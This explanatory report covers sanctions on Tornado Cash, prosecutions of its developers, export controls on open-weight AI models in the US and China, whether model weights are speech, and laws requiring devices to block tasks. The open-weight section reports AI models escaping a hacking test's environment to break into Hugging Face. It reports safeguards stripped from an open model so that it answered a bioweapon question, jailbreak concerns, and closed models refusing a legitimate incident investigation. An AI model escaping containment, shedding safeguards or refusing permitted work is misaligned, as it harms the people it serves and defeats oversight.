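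The ruling does not protect software that somebody still controls. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash*, a law firm's analysis, says that many groups running similar projects keep some power over them and so would probably not be protected. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* points to legislation that requires some smart contracts to be upgradable, and warns that developers who comply may expose their programs to sanctions. This gives developers a bad incentive to give up the power to stop criminals from using their software, because keeping it can expose the software to sanctions.

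Willett acknowledged that leaving uncontrollable technology outside the law has drawbacks, and suggested that Congress might update the statute. The panel did not decide whether the Treasury could sanction Tornado Cash as an organisation. The ruling also did not legalise business with the Lazarus Group, which was already on the blacklist.

The U.S. Department of the Treasury told the Texas court in its *Notice* (2025) that it had removed Tornado Cash from the sanctions list on 21 March 2025. Its explanation, quoted in Steptoe's *Treasury Department Delists Tornado Cash Following the Fifth Circuit’s Decision*, cited "novel legal and policy issues" and did not admit that the sanctions were unlawful. The Treasury also argued that the delisting gave the users everything they were entitled to and ended the case. The users disagreed and asked for a judgment anyway, as Paul Hastings' *A Whirlwind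 of Change* recounts. In late April the judge declared the listing unlawful and barred the Treasury from enforcing it.

### Sanctions on a project's people

The Treasury can still sanction the people who write software. When OFAC, its sanctions office, delisted Tornado Cash, it kept one person's property blocked. The DeFi Education Fund's *Treasury Department Officially Delists Sanctions on Tornado Cash* names Semenov as the developer who stayed on the list.

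Sanctions also affected developers of Linux, the open-source operating system that runs most web servers. In October 2024 Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior developer, removed about a dozen people, most of them with Russian email addresses, from the file listing who maintains each part of the kernel, the core of the system. He cited unspecified "compliance requirements" and said they could return if they provided enough documentation. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, refused to reverse the change. James Bottomley, another senior developer, later said lawyers had told them that nobody could stay in the file if their employer was on the Treasury's sanctions list or belonged to a company that was.

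The developers' code stayed in Linux, and people in Russia could still download, run and change it, but the developers lost their official role in reviewing and approving other people's changes. The Linux Foundation, which supports the project, is an American organisation, so sanctions could reach it, unlike the Tornado Cash pools. The project lost experienced reviewers, and the removals upset contributors who had thought of Linux as international. Russia's digital ministry responded with plans for a separate Linux community.

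### Are developers liable for what others do with their code?

Prosecution can harm a developer more than sanctions can, because it can end in prison. In May 2024 a Dutch court sentenced Pertsev to 64 months for money laundering, and he appealed. American prosecutors charged Storm with conspiring to launder money, to violate sanctions and to operate an unlicensed money-transmitting business. In August 2025 a Manhattan jury convicted him on the unlicensed-business charge but could not agree on the other two, according to Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm*. Prosecutors asked for a retrial in early October 2026 on those two charges.

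Storm asked the judge, Katherine Polk Failla, to acquit him, arguing that the evidence was legally insufficient. Protos' *Judge can’t decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted* reports that she did not decide at a hearing in April 2026. His lawyers argued that he had maintained a lawful tool for ordinary people and was not an accomplice of the criminals who also used it, and that convicting him would criminalise publishing decentralised software. The prosecutors replied that he had knowingly helped money launderers and profited from it. Their sanctions charge is that he continued to operate Tornado Cash after the Treasury had listed it.

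The prosecutors have a good case that they are punishing conduct, because none of the charges is for publishing code. Somebody had to maintain the website that made the pools easy to use, and the developers could have added checks there even after they gave up control of the pools. Courts have found cases against people who run a mixer themselves easier. Roman Sterlingov operated Bitcoin Fog, which took customers' bitcoin into its own accounts before paying it out. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction in September 2026. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* describes the opinion as concerning the place of trial and the forensic evidence.

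Storm's case is harder because he never held users' money. Treasury guidance from 2019 said that merely supplying anonymising software does not make someone a money transmitter, so developers had reason to think that the law on money transmitters did not apply to them. Before the trial, prosecutors dropped the claim that Storm had failed to register the business and relied on a part of the law that covers knowingly transmitting criminal money. But the developer of any popular privacy tool will eventually learn that criminals use it. If that knowledge makes routine maintenance a crime, lawful developers have good reason to worry. One prosecutor added to the alarm at the April hearing by implying that even people whose money the mixer had pooled with criminals' money might be liable.

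Two weeks after the verdict, Matthew Galeotti, then head of the Justice Department's criminal division, tried to calm these fears by saying that the department would not bring new charges of this kind against developers whose software is truly decentralised and never takes custody of users' money. A later administration could withdraw this policy, and the department went on defending Storm's conviction.

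Nobody has reliably counted the projects that developers abandoned because of these cases, and many of those who warn of a chilling effect work for cryptocurrency lobby groups. A chilling effect is still plausible, since GitHub took down lawful code within hours and the builders changed course within weeks of a single ruling. The effect is probably strongest among people who maintain software or run a website for it, because a developer can lower the risk by publishing the code and no longer maintaining it. Lawful users then get no security fixes, and investigators have nobody to ask for help.

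## Open-weight AI models: restrictions in the United States and China

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told the American AI company Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreigner could use its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

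Officials probably wanted that result. One of them told the news site Axios that the administration had first tried, and failed, to get Anthropic to pause the release. They seem to have feared that a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards, could give unapproved users access to Fable's hacking abilities. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* describes the order as a de facto licensing system, and an arbitrary one because the government had set no test or threshold in advance. By the end of the month, more than 100 American institutions had regained access to Mythos, according to thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, but the public still did not have access to Fable.

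The order took effect so quickly because Anthropic's models run on servers it controls. Customers send requests over the Internet and get answers, but never receive a copy of the model. If Anthropic had published Fable's weights in May, the same order could have required it to delete its own download page, but everyone who had already downloaded the weights would have kept a working model.

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of the largest closed models, those trained with at least 10^26 arithmetic operations (FLOP). The rule exempted published weights. *The open weight paradox*, a post on LessWrong, quotes the department's reasoning that the benefits of unlicensed publication "currently outweigh the risks posed by those models". The exemption also covered nearly every model made by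 further training a published one, since this takes only a tiny fraction of the original computation. A developer might therefore have needed a licence to send weights to one foreign partner but not to publish them worldwide. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

Most of the leading open-weight models now come from China, so American arguments about banning weights are mostly about Chinese companies. In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled American ones, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban imports of AI technology developed in China. Critics pointed out that under the bill as written, an American who downloaded DeepSeek's weights might face up to 20 years in prison. Congress has not passed the bill.

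The executive branch has been more cautious. Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that by June 2026 a panel of officials from several agencies had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. The Entity List names foreign organisations that nobody may supply with controlled American goods or technology without a licence. Adding DeepSeek would make it harder for the company to buy chips, but would not in itself stop Americans from downloading its models, because a download brings technology into the United States.

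On 16 July Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, launched a model called Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights on 27 July. One independent ranking put it third in the world and another put it second, although Moonshot said it still trailed the best closed models. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) describes how US officials reacted within a week. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of covert "distillation" on an industrial scale, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said that sanctions and Entity List designations "will be on the table".

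Moonshot denies that K3's gains came from distillation and credits changes to the model's design. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, also doubted that distillation could explain K3's performance, even though OpenAI is one of the companies complaining of it. Anthropic said in September that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation campaigns by Chinese developers, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. If Moonshot did copy American models, that is a reason to punish Moonshot, but it doesn't show that K3's weights are dangerous in the hands of an American who downloads them.

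The separate argument that open-weight models are dangerous still mostly concerned future models. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* noted that K3 trailed the leading Western models by a wide margin on tests of hacking ability. That gap may not last long, since the UK's AI Security Institute found in July that the best open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the frontier, and the models it tested were older than K3.

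Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI runs on, organised an open letter against restricting open weights. OpenAI and Google did not sign at first but did so within days (Masnick, 2026). Anthropic, which has never released an open-weight model, did not sign. It said it also opposed a ban, but Masnick accused it of wanting to ban everything that makes such models good. Almost everyone in this dispute has an interest in the outcome. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs the models, Microsoft and Google sell access to them, and OpenAI and Anthropic lose customers to cheaper Chinese rivals. The New York Times reported, according to The Decoder, that OpenAI and Anthropic were lobbying privately to restrict Chinese open models, even though OpenAI had signed the letter. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, sees the dispute as less about what AI can do than about who may build, copy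 and distribute it.

The same Times report said that the White House preferred bans on particular models to a blanket ban. As far as public reporting shows, by early December 2026 it had imposed neither and had not put Moonshot on the Entity List. The voluntary safety review that the administration set up in the summer apparently excludes all open-weight models. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) attributes this exclusion partly to the industry's campaign.

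The government instead restricted access to computing power. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November restricts overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that some operators already providing this service need permission to continue after 17 February 2027. A person who knows Moonshot's operations told Reuters that losing all overseas computing could stretch the gap between the company's major releases from six months to a year or more, and delay its next flagship, Kimi K4, until about the middle of 2027. The forecast is anonymous and was made when the rule was only a week old. The rule is aimed at the training of future models and does not affect copies of K3.

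### Who would a ban stop?

Critics of a ban point out that nobody can recall a published file. The AI reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes and disagrees with, argues that weights spread around the world in minutes. An American law cannot delete the copies abroad, and people who intend harm would download one. On this view, a ban would stop only law-abiding American companies and researchers.

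MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, questions how easy it would be to get and use an outlawed model. Users would have to find the weights on a platform such as Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, or rent servers to run them from a company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law can reach all of these companies. He argues that a banned model would survive only in the kind of places that sell stolen credit cards, and that ordinary businesses would stay away. He points out that governments ban guns, copyright infringement and child pornography even though some people break those laws. He calls a general ban on open models "a terrible idea" and wants to outlaw only those that fail a safety assessment.

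How far he is right depends on the size of the model. Kimi K3 has more than two trillion parameters. Compressed to four bits each, two trillion parameters take up 1,000 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip introduced in 2022, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights alone would take 13 of them, and running the model takes more memory. A patient user can make do with slower, cheaper memory, but serving many people or running a large number of copies at once requires a data centre. A model with eight billion parameters, compressed the same way, takes up four gigabytes and runs on an ordinary laptop, where no cloud company can see it.

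Cloud companies run many of these models. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* lists Amazon, Microsoft and two specialist firms, Together AI and Fireworks, among the companies that can offer customers open models. Users can also run the models on their own hardware. If the government told American hosts to drop a model as large as K3, most American businesses using it would probably have to switch to another model. The sanctions on Tornado Cash had a similar effect, driving away most of its users without stopping the program.

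This obstacle could shrink, because developers keep finding ways to get more out of smaller models. In November the Chinese developer Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, and claimed that it matched models three or four times its size. If that is true, five H100s can hold a model as capable as those larger ones, with its weights stored at four bits each. A capability that needs a data centre this year may need only a small office's equipment a few years later. A hosting ban therefore delays access to any given capability, but it is hard to predict for how long.

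Some of the most worrying users do not need an American host, because foreign governments have their own data centres and foreign companies can rent from providers that ignore American law. MacCarthy accepts that offshore facilities are the real enforcement problem. He proposes cooperation with China, which already works with the United States against child-pornography networks and online scam centres. Cooperation might work for a model that both governments think could help someone start a pandemic, but it is much less likely for one that the American government dislikes because it undercuts American companies.

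Governments could instead let companies publish weights but require built-in safeguards, though users can remove these, sometimes in minutes. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a nonprofit, asked a Chinese open-weight model stripped of its safeguards how to make poliovirus in order to start a pandemic, and it answered. MacCarthy does not say whether the answer would have worked. He replies that people can also strip the safeguards from closed models, for example by training them further. But a company that hosts a model can notice this and cut the customer off, or withdraw the model, as Anthropic did in June. Developers lose this control once they publish the weights, which is why Khawam thinks export controls can still reduce the risk only if they apply at the right chokepoints.

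Any ban also has to distinguish between commercial hosting and all business use. In July 2026 OpenAI models taking a hacking test escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face tried to investigate with leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then ran GLM 5.2, another Z.AI model, on its own hardware. Uren says the model went through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would usually take days, without any sensitive data leaving the company. A ban on commercial hosting would not have prevented this if Hugging Face already had the weights, but a ban on all business use would have, leaving the company with weaker tools than its attacker. Criminals also use open-weight models. The security company CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's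 model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries.

### Whether weights are speech

Anyone who challenged an American ban on publishing weights would probably argue that weights are speech. *Junger* gives source code some protection because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but the case did not involve AI models. *The open weight paradox* treats it as settled that a rule against publishing code must meet the courts' strictest test. That overstates the law, because the judges in *Junger* discussed only intermediate scrutiny, which is easier for the government to pass.

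Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights fall outside First Amendment protection. His first premise is that code counts as speech only when people use it mainly to communicate with each other, so conveying information about itself isn't enough. He borrows two examples from Orin Kerr, a law professor who criticised *Junger*: handing over a new padlock is the best way to explain it, and robbing a bank is the most instructive way to teach bank robbery, but neither act is speech.

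His second premise is that people share weights mainly so that machines can run them. The third is that nobody can read the weights. He prints the source code of a toy model beside its weights. Anyone who knows the basics of the programming language can follow the code, but a skilled engineer can get nothing from the numbers without running the model or doing a complicated analysis. He considers the objection that scientific data are also unreadable and may still be protected, but replies that people mainly use weights to make a computer do something, whereas data describe the world.

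Rozenshtein allows some exceptions. If someone published weights as a protest against AI regulation, a court would have to consider the government's reasons. Users may also have a right to run a model, just as the government could not ban the sale of a video game merely because nobody reads its compiled code. He answers that most people use AI through the cloud and don't need the weights. This answer is weaker against a hosting ban, which would also stop people from using the banned model through the cloud, although they could still use many other models.

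*Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (Paradis, 2024) makes the best-developed case for the other side. Michel Paradis, a lawyer who also teaches at Columbia, separates an AI system's algorithms from its weights. The algorithms are instructions, and courts have let governments restrict instructions fairly freely, for example on evading tax or making drugs. He regards the weights as data, which in a language model encode an enormous collection of human writing. The developers choose what goes into that collection, and a model trained only on transcripts from Fox News would answer differently from one trained on MSNBC. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court said that compiling other people's speech is itself expression, even if algorithms do much of the compiling. Paradis questions at what point encoding the material as numbers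 would remove the protection if both the material and its selection are speech. He concludes that courts should apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling interest and a narrowly drawn law.

Paradis answers the objection that nobody can read weights by noting that nobody can read the pits on a CD either, and that courts protect instrumental music even though it states no idea. The CD comparison is the weaker of the two, because a CD player gives back the song that the musicians recorded, while a language model produces sentences that nobody wrote. Paradis admits that models abstract their material far more than a recording does, but doubts that this matters under existing law. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, by Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Rozenshtein, makes a similar objection. A chatbot might declare that Paul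 is the best Beatle when the user and everyone at the company disagree, so it is hard to say which human is speaking. The article still accepts that some laws on AI could be unconstitutional.

Rozenshtein's view seems closer to how people use weights, but Paradis is right that a developer's choices can give a model a point of view. A legislature could avoid much of this dispute by basing restrictions on a capability, such as a model's measured ability to hack computers, because American courts mostly reserve strict scrutiny for laws that target what speech says. The appeals court in *Corley* used similar reasoning when it upheld the order against posting a program for copying DVDs. A law against models that express Chinese political views would be much more vulnerable. Moonshot, as a foreign company abroad, probably has no First Amendment rights of its own, but Americans may have a right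 to receive what it publishes. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required the post office to hold communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it.

A licensing system, in which a regulator has to clear a model in advance, also raises the problem of prior restraint. Mark (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, expects the First Amendment to protect a model's algorithms but not its weights. Even if courts protected more than that, he thinks licensing would probably survive as an administrative prior restraint, which judges tolerate if it has proper safeguards. He also raises the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance. Mark did this work under the supervision of Aaron Scher at MIRI, the institute of Yudkowsky and Soares,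 which favours strict limits on AI. MIRI presents the paper as a starting point, on a subject outside its team's expertise.

In October, *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) proposed that the government build free-speech protections into any licensing system for weights from the start, rather than wait until it is settled whether weights are speech. The safeguards from *Freedman*, such as a short deadline and prompt review by a judge, are the obvious template. Clear criteria and a deadline would also give an official less room to favour or punish a particular company, as some suspected the June order against Anthropic did.

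These safeguards suit model weights less well than the films at issue in *Freedman*. A regulator can reverse a wrongful refusal by granting the licence later, but cannot recall weights once they are released. Regulators therefore have reason to take their time over testing, while the *Freedman* rules are meant to prevent delay. Congress could set a deadline long enough for serious tests, but the courts would then have to decide whether several months still counts as short.

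### China's Announcement No. 48

China's government can act before publication more easily than the American government can, because the companies that publish the strongest open weights are in China. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries issued Announcement No. 48, a draft that would add 40 technologies to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports. Of the 23 that concern AI, the ministries propose to forbid the export of six and require a licence for the other 17.

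Licences would cover the core technology of large models, including weights, source code and model design. According to ChinaTalk (2026), a model would need a licence if it passes any of three thresholds. The first is 10^26 FLOP of training computation, the figure in the withdrawn American rule. No released Chinese model is thought to have reached it, and the largest used about a fifth as much. The second is two trillion parameters, which four Chinese models have reached, including Kimi K3. The third is a ranking in the world's top ten.

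The ministries need the second threshold because many Chinese models use a "mixture of experts", in which only a small part of the model works on each piece of text. Training takes roughly six operations for each active parameter and each piece of text. One of Alibaba's Qwen models has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which, to judge by its name, 95 billion are active at a time. If Alibaba trained it on 30 trillion pieces of text, it needed about 1.7 × 10^25 operations, well below the first threshold. A model of the same size that used all its parameters would need about 4.3 × 10^26, well above it. The second threshold covers both models because it counts all parameters. But companies choose how many parameters a model has, so they could avoid this threshold by stopping just short of two trillion.

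The top-ten test is much vaguer. The draft mentions overall performance, specialised abilities, safety, training efficiency and worldwide use, but does not specify whose rankings count. Rankings often differ, and a cheap model could qualify through its popularity alone. An exporter would struggle to know in advance whether it needs a licence, and the answer could change whenever a competitor releases a better model.

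The draft is broad, but it restricts open publication fairly lightly. It exempts AI technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers, so Kimi K3's published weights should stay outside the rules. For new releases of restricted technology, the Commerce Ministry promises automatic licences, which would generally let companies export as soon as they file, according to the ministry's statement in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). The details of these licences are not yet public, and the ministry could later stop granting them automatically. ChinaTalk notes that the exemption gives companies a reason to release their largest models before the rules become final.

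Foreigners could also keep using restricted models through websites, apps and online services, which the ministry does not count as technology exports. Installing a restricted model on computers abroad would count as an export, though a company that uses its own overseas cloud could get an automatic licence. American practice is nearly the reverse. In June the Commerce Department treated online access to Anthropic's models as an export, while its 2025 rule would have left published weights unrestricted.

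One part of the announcement took effect on 16 October and requires companies to register with the Commerce Ministry before exporting any of the listed technologies. This applies even to exports that were already under way. It covers selling or licensing the technology for use abroad and transferring control of the company that owns it to a foreigner, and the ministry can add other cases. According to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a guide by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, registration is not a licence. It gives the government a record of who is exporting what, and to whom, before the final rules exist. ChinaTalk found no precedent for such a duty in earlier revisions of the list.

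Early experience suggests that registration does not prevent publication. A social-media account linked to Chinese state television said that within a week DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing (relayed in etnet's *【ＡＩ】玉淵譚天：DeepSeek及MiniMax已完成開源和海外授權使用*, 2026). The account had an interest in reassuring people, but its claim at least shows what the authorities wanted other companies to believe.

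The proposed prohibitions may affect companies more than the licences do. One would cover AI that writes malicious code and can attack critical infrastructure, defence systems or core government networks. The promised automatic licences apply only to restricted technology, so a company could not use one to publish a model that fell under this ban. A company's safest course is to make sure its model is not good enough at hacking to be covered.

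Several companies have moved in that direction. Tencent removed some hacking abilities from its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro, as Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights. The draft probably influenced these decisions, but a summer of AI hacking incidents had also given the companies reason for caution, and Alibaba may earn more from a model that customers cannot run themselves. Xiaojian Li, who founded an AI safety company, thinks that leaving hacking material out of the training data makes misuse harder at a reasonable cost, but says no method eliminates the risk.

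The public consultation closed on 15 November, and the ministries do not appear to have published a final list by early December. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) warned exporters on 20 November that both the technologies and the activities to register were still unsettled. Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026) said on 1 December that the ministries had still to determine the final scope. Until they do, Chinese companies can publish large models after registering them, but do not know whether the next version will need a licence.

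## Laws that require devices to refuse certain tasks

Export controls and sanctions apply to people who publish, supply or use software. A government can also regulate devices, by letting manufacturers sell only those that block certain tasks. American officials and legislators have tried this for copied films, television recordings and gun parts. A California law also requires operating systems to prompt users for their age and pass the answer to apps.

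### How a device lock works

Phones and games consoles already contain locks that block unapproved software. Like PGP, these locks use a pair of keys, but they use them to sign files rather than scramble them. The manufacturer keeps the private key secret and writes the matching public key into the device's chip, in memory that nobody can change after the device leaves the factory.

To approve a program, the manufacturer runs it through a one-way hash function, like the one Bernstein used in Snuffle, to produce a number that serves as the program's fingerprint. The manufacturer uses the private key to turn this fingerprint into a signature, which it attaches to the program. The device computes the fingerprint itself and uses the public key to check that the signature matches.

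Small numbers can show how RSA, a common signature method, works. Suppose the program's fingerprint is 4, the public key is the pair 3 and 33, and the private key is 7. The manufacturer raises 4 to the seventh power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. To check it, the device cubes 16, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the fingerprint. If somebody alters the program so that its fingerprint becomes 5, the old signature no longer matches, and making a new one requires the private key. Anyone can work out this private key by factoring 33 into 3 and 11, but real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long that nobody knows how to factor.

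When the device starts, the chip runs a small program from its permanent memory that checks the signature on the start-up software. The start-up software then checks the operating system, which checks each app. If a signature is missing or wrong, the device won't run the software. iPhones work this way, and Apple has to sign an app before an ordinary owner can install it. Some Android phones let owners switch off the check on the operating system, though this usually erases their data. Games consoles are stricter. Doctorow described how Nintendo's 3DS checked for changes to its built-in software and permanently disabled itself if it found any.

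Manufacturers cannot always repair a lock that fails. In 2018 researchers disclosed a flaw in the permanent start-up code of the Nintendo Switch console. Nintendo could correct the chips in new consoles but not in the millions it had already sold, because it could not rewrite the code in those.

A legal mandate could use the same technology but let the state influence what the manufacturer signs. According to Doctorow, human-rights activists warned that repressive governments would probably refuse to approve PC operating systems that lacked hidden surveillance.

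### What an open-source user loses

An open-source licence lets people change a program, but a locked device won't run the changed version. TiVo, an early digital video recorder, ran on Linux. The company published its modified source code, as the licence required, but the recorder ran only versions that TiVo had signed.

Owners can lose the freedom to choose what software they run after buying a device, as happened with Sony's PlayStation 3. Sony originally let owners install Linux, and the US Air Force linked more than 1,700 of the consoles into a supercomputer. In 2010 Sony removed the feature in a software update, citing security. Owners who refused the update kept Linux but lost online play.

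The Free Software Foundation, which writes the most widely used family of open-source licences, responded to TiVo in 2007 with version 3 of its General Public License. A company that sells a consumer device containing software under this licence must normally give buyers whatever they need to install a modified version. If a law forbids this, the company may not distribute the software. A law requiring locked devices could therefore prevent manufacturers from legally using some open-source programs, even if the law does not mention them. Linux stayed on version 2, partly because Torvalds disliked the new condition, so companies can still sell locked devices that run it.

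### The DMCA and the DVD case

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 put the 1996 copyright treaty into American law. It bans breaking a lock that controls access to a copyrighted work, and supplying tools to do so. The Copyright Office considers exemptions every three years. Since 2010, exemptions have let owners unlock their phones to install other software, but they don't allow anyone to distribute the tools that most owners would need.

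The DMCA mostly protects locks that companies choose to add. Under one clause, makers of electronics and computers need not design their products to respond to any particular protection measure. But Congress made an exception for video cassette recorders. Film companies spoiled copies of their tapes by adding a signal that disrupted the circuit a recorder uses to adjust the picture. The DMCA required manufacturers to keep building recorders that the signal could disrupt. They could comply easily because a few large companies made these machines and each machine did one job.

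DVDs caused more trouble because people could also play them on computers. The studios scrambled the films, and companies that made players got the keys by signing a contract to keep them secret. A volunteer project could not sign such a contract and also publish its source code, because the code would reveal the keys. In 1999 Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, and two people he knew online released DeCSS, a program that unscrambled DVDs. Johansen said they wanted to play films on Linux.

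Eric Corley, who published the hacker magazine *2600*, posted DeCSS on its website, and the studios sued him. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, upheld an order that banned him from posting the program or knowingly linking to it. Judge Jon Newman treated code as speech, as the judges in *Junger* had, but reasoned that the order was aimed at what DeCSS makes a computer do, so it needed to meet only intermediate scrutiny. He also held that people who want to quote from a film have no right to the most convenient method and could instead point a camera at the screen.

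The studios won the case but did not get rid of DeCSS, which had already spread around the world. Norwegian courts acquitted Johansen. Many Linux users still play DVDs with an unlocking program they download separately, because Linux distributors prefer not to include it. The law kept such programs out of many lawful products but barely hindered people who wanted to copy a film.

### The Hollings bill and the broadcast flag

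In March 2002 Senator Ernest Hollings introduced a bill to put approved copy protection in every "digital media device". He defined this as any hardware or software that copies digital works, turns them into pictures or sound, or retrieves them for other hardware or software that does. That covers a PC, its operating system and most media programs. Manufacturers, copyright owners and consumer groups would have had a year to agree on a standard before the FCC could impose one. Hollings also wanted any software in the standard to be based on open-source code. This would have made the protection easy to inspect, but also easy to remove unless the hardware blocked modified versions.

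A large company could have licensed the approved technology and passed on the cost. A volunteer project could have added the protection to its own release, but could not have stopped other programmers from deleting it. To comply fully, the project would have needed to stop people from changing the program, which would then no longer have been open-source.

The bill never reached a vote. Disney and other film companies supported it, but the much larger computer industry did not want the government to decide how it designed its products. Senator Patrick Leahy, whose committee handled copyright law, also opposed it. In January 2003 the record companies' trade group agreed with computer-industry groups to oppose such mandates, which left the film studios with fewer allies.

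The studios had more success with a narrower proposal. In November 2003 the FCC ordered that television receivers sold from July 2005 recognise a "broadcast flag", a marker in the digital signal indicating that copying should be limited. Receivers could pass flagged programmes only to approved outputs and recorders, and had to resist tampering by ordinary users. Volunteers working on GNU Radio, a set of open-source radio programs, had already written a television receiver in software. It could not meet the tampering rule, because any user could delete the code that checked for the flag.

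The American Library Association and other groups sued. In May 2005, less than two months before the deadline, a federal appeals court in Washington struck down the rule. Judge Harry Edwards held that Congress had let the FCC regulate the transmission of programmes, but not what a receiver does with them after that. He did not find that a broadcast flag would violate free speech, so Congress could still have authorised one. Congress did not do so. Viewers now watch many programmes on streaming services, which add their own copy protection without being required to.

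### Defense Distributed and the right to publish gun files

In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas group that wants everyone to be able to make guns at home, published files for 3D-printing a mostly plastic pistol. The State Department told the group to take the files down while officials decided whether the arms export rules covered them. People had already downloaded them about 100,000 times in two days.

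Defense Distributed sued in 2015 and argued, as Bernstein had, that the licensing rules were a prior restraint. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit refused to suspend the rules during the lawsuit. Two of the three judges thought the possible harm to national security outweighed the harm to the group, without deciding whether the files were speech. The Trump administration settled in 2018 and agreed to allow publication, but several states sued to stop it. In 2020 the government moved control of most of these files to the Commerce Department, under the rule that keeps machine-ready gun files export-controlled even when they are public.

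Defense Distributed also challenged a New Jersey law against distributing printable gun files. In 2026 the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, ruled that the First Amendment can protect code, but that a challenger must show that the particular code is expressive. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2026), the court reasoned that code is "inherently functional". A federal judge in Florida then applied this reasoning to California's law on gun files and found too little evidence that the files in the case were expressive. This test gives programmers less protection than *Junger* did, though a group that uses its files to teach or explain a design might still meet it.

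### Printers that refuse to make gun parts

These laws let states punish people who share gun files, but they don't remove the copies online, so some legislators have turned to regulating the printers. New York passed the first such law on 27 May 2026. It bans anyone from selling or delivering a 3D printer in the state without "blocking technology" (New York State Senate, *Three-dimensional printers*, 2026). A working group first has to recommend standards, and it can find that the idea is not yet feasible. The ban would start in about May 2029, according to Fabbaloo's *New York’s New 3D Printing Legislation Raises Questions About Feasibility*. The same package makes it a crime to unlawfully possess or share blueprints for illegal guns (*As California Debates AB 2047, New York’s Law Targeting 3D Printed Guns*, 2026).

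California followed on 26 September with AB 2047, but its rule may never take effect. Under the text in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026), the state's Department of Justice must check every three months, starting by July 2027, whether the standards organisation ASTM International has published a standard for blocking technology. If a published standard shows that the technology is feasible, the department has up to two years to write its own rules, and a ban on selling printers without the technology starts a year after that. If ASTM has published nothing by July 2029, the department can stop checking. As of June, according to the California Senate Public Safety Committee's *AB 2047* (2026), ASTM expected to publish only a few months before September 2028. If the department then took its full two years, the ban would start around mid-2031.

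Earlier, much stricter drafts would have fined sellers up to $25,000 per violation, set up a public list of approved models and made it a crime to disable the blocker in order to make guns. Tom's Hardware's *California Assembly passes 3D printer bill* reported that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) feared this crime would affect people who install open-source software on their printers. Successive drafts in CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026) show that legislators dropped the crime and the list. They also dropped an exemption for industrial printers, according to *California Signs 3D Printer Gun-Blocking Bill Into Law* (2026), so it is unclear exactly which printers the law covers.

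*California's new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes existing machines as exempt, so people who already own a printer can keep using it. But they may not be able to sell it. The June draft allowed private resale of older machines, whereas the final text bans the sale of any printer without the technology and contains no such exception, though the department could add one.

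### False matches

A 3D design usually begins as a file that describes an object's surface. A program called a slicer divides the object into thin layers and turns them into instructions for moving the nozzle. The printer's firmware, its built-in software, then carries out the instructions. Under the June draft of AB 2047, the firmware could check the instructions before printing, or the printer could accept instructions only from an approved slicer that had already checked the design. The second method needs a device lock because the printer has to confirm where its instructions came from.

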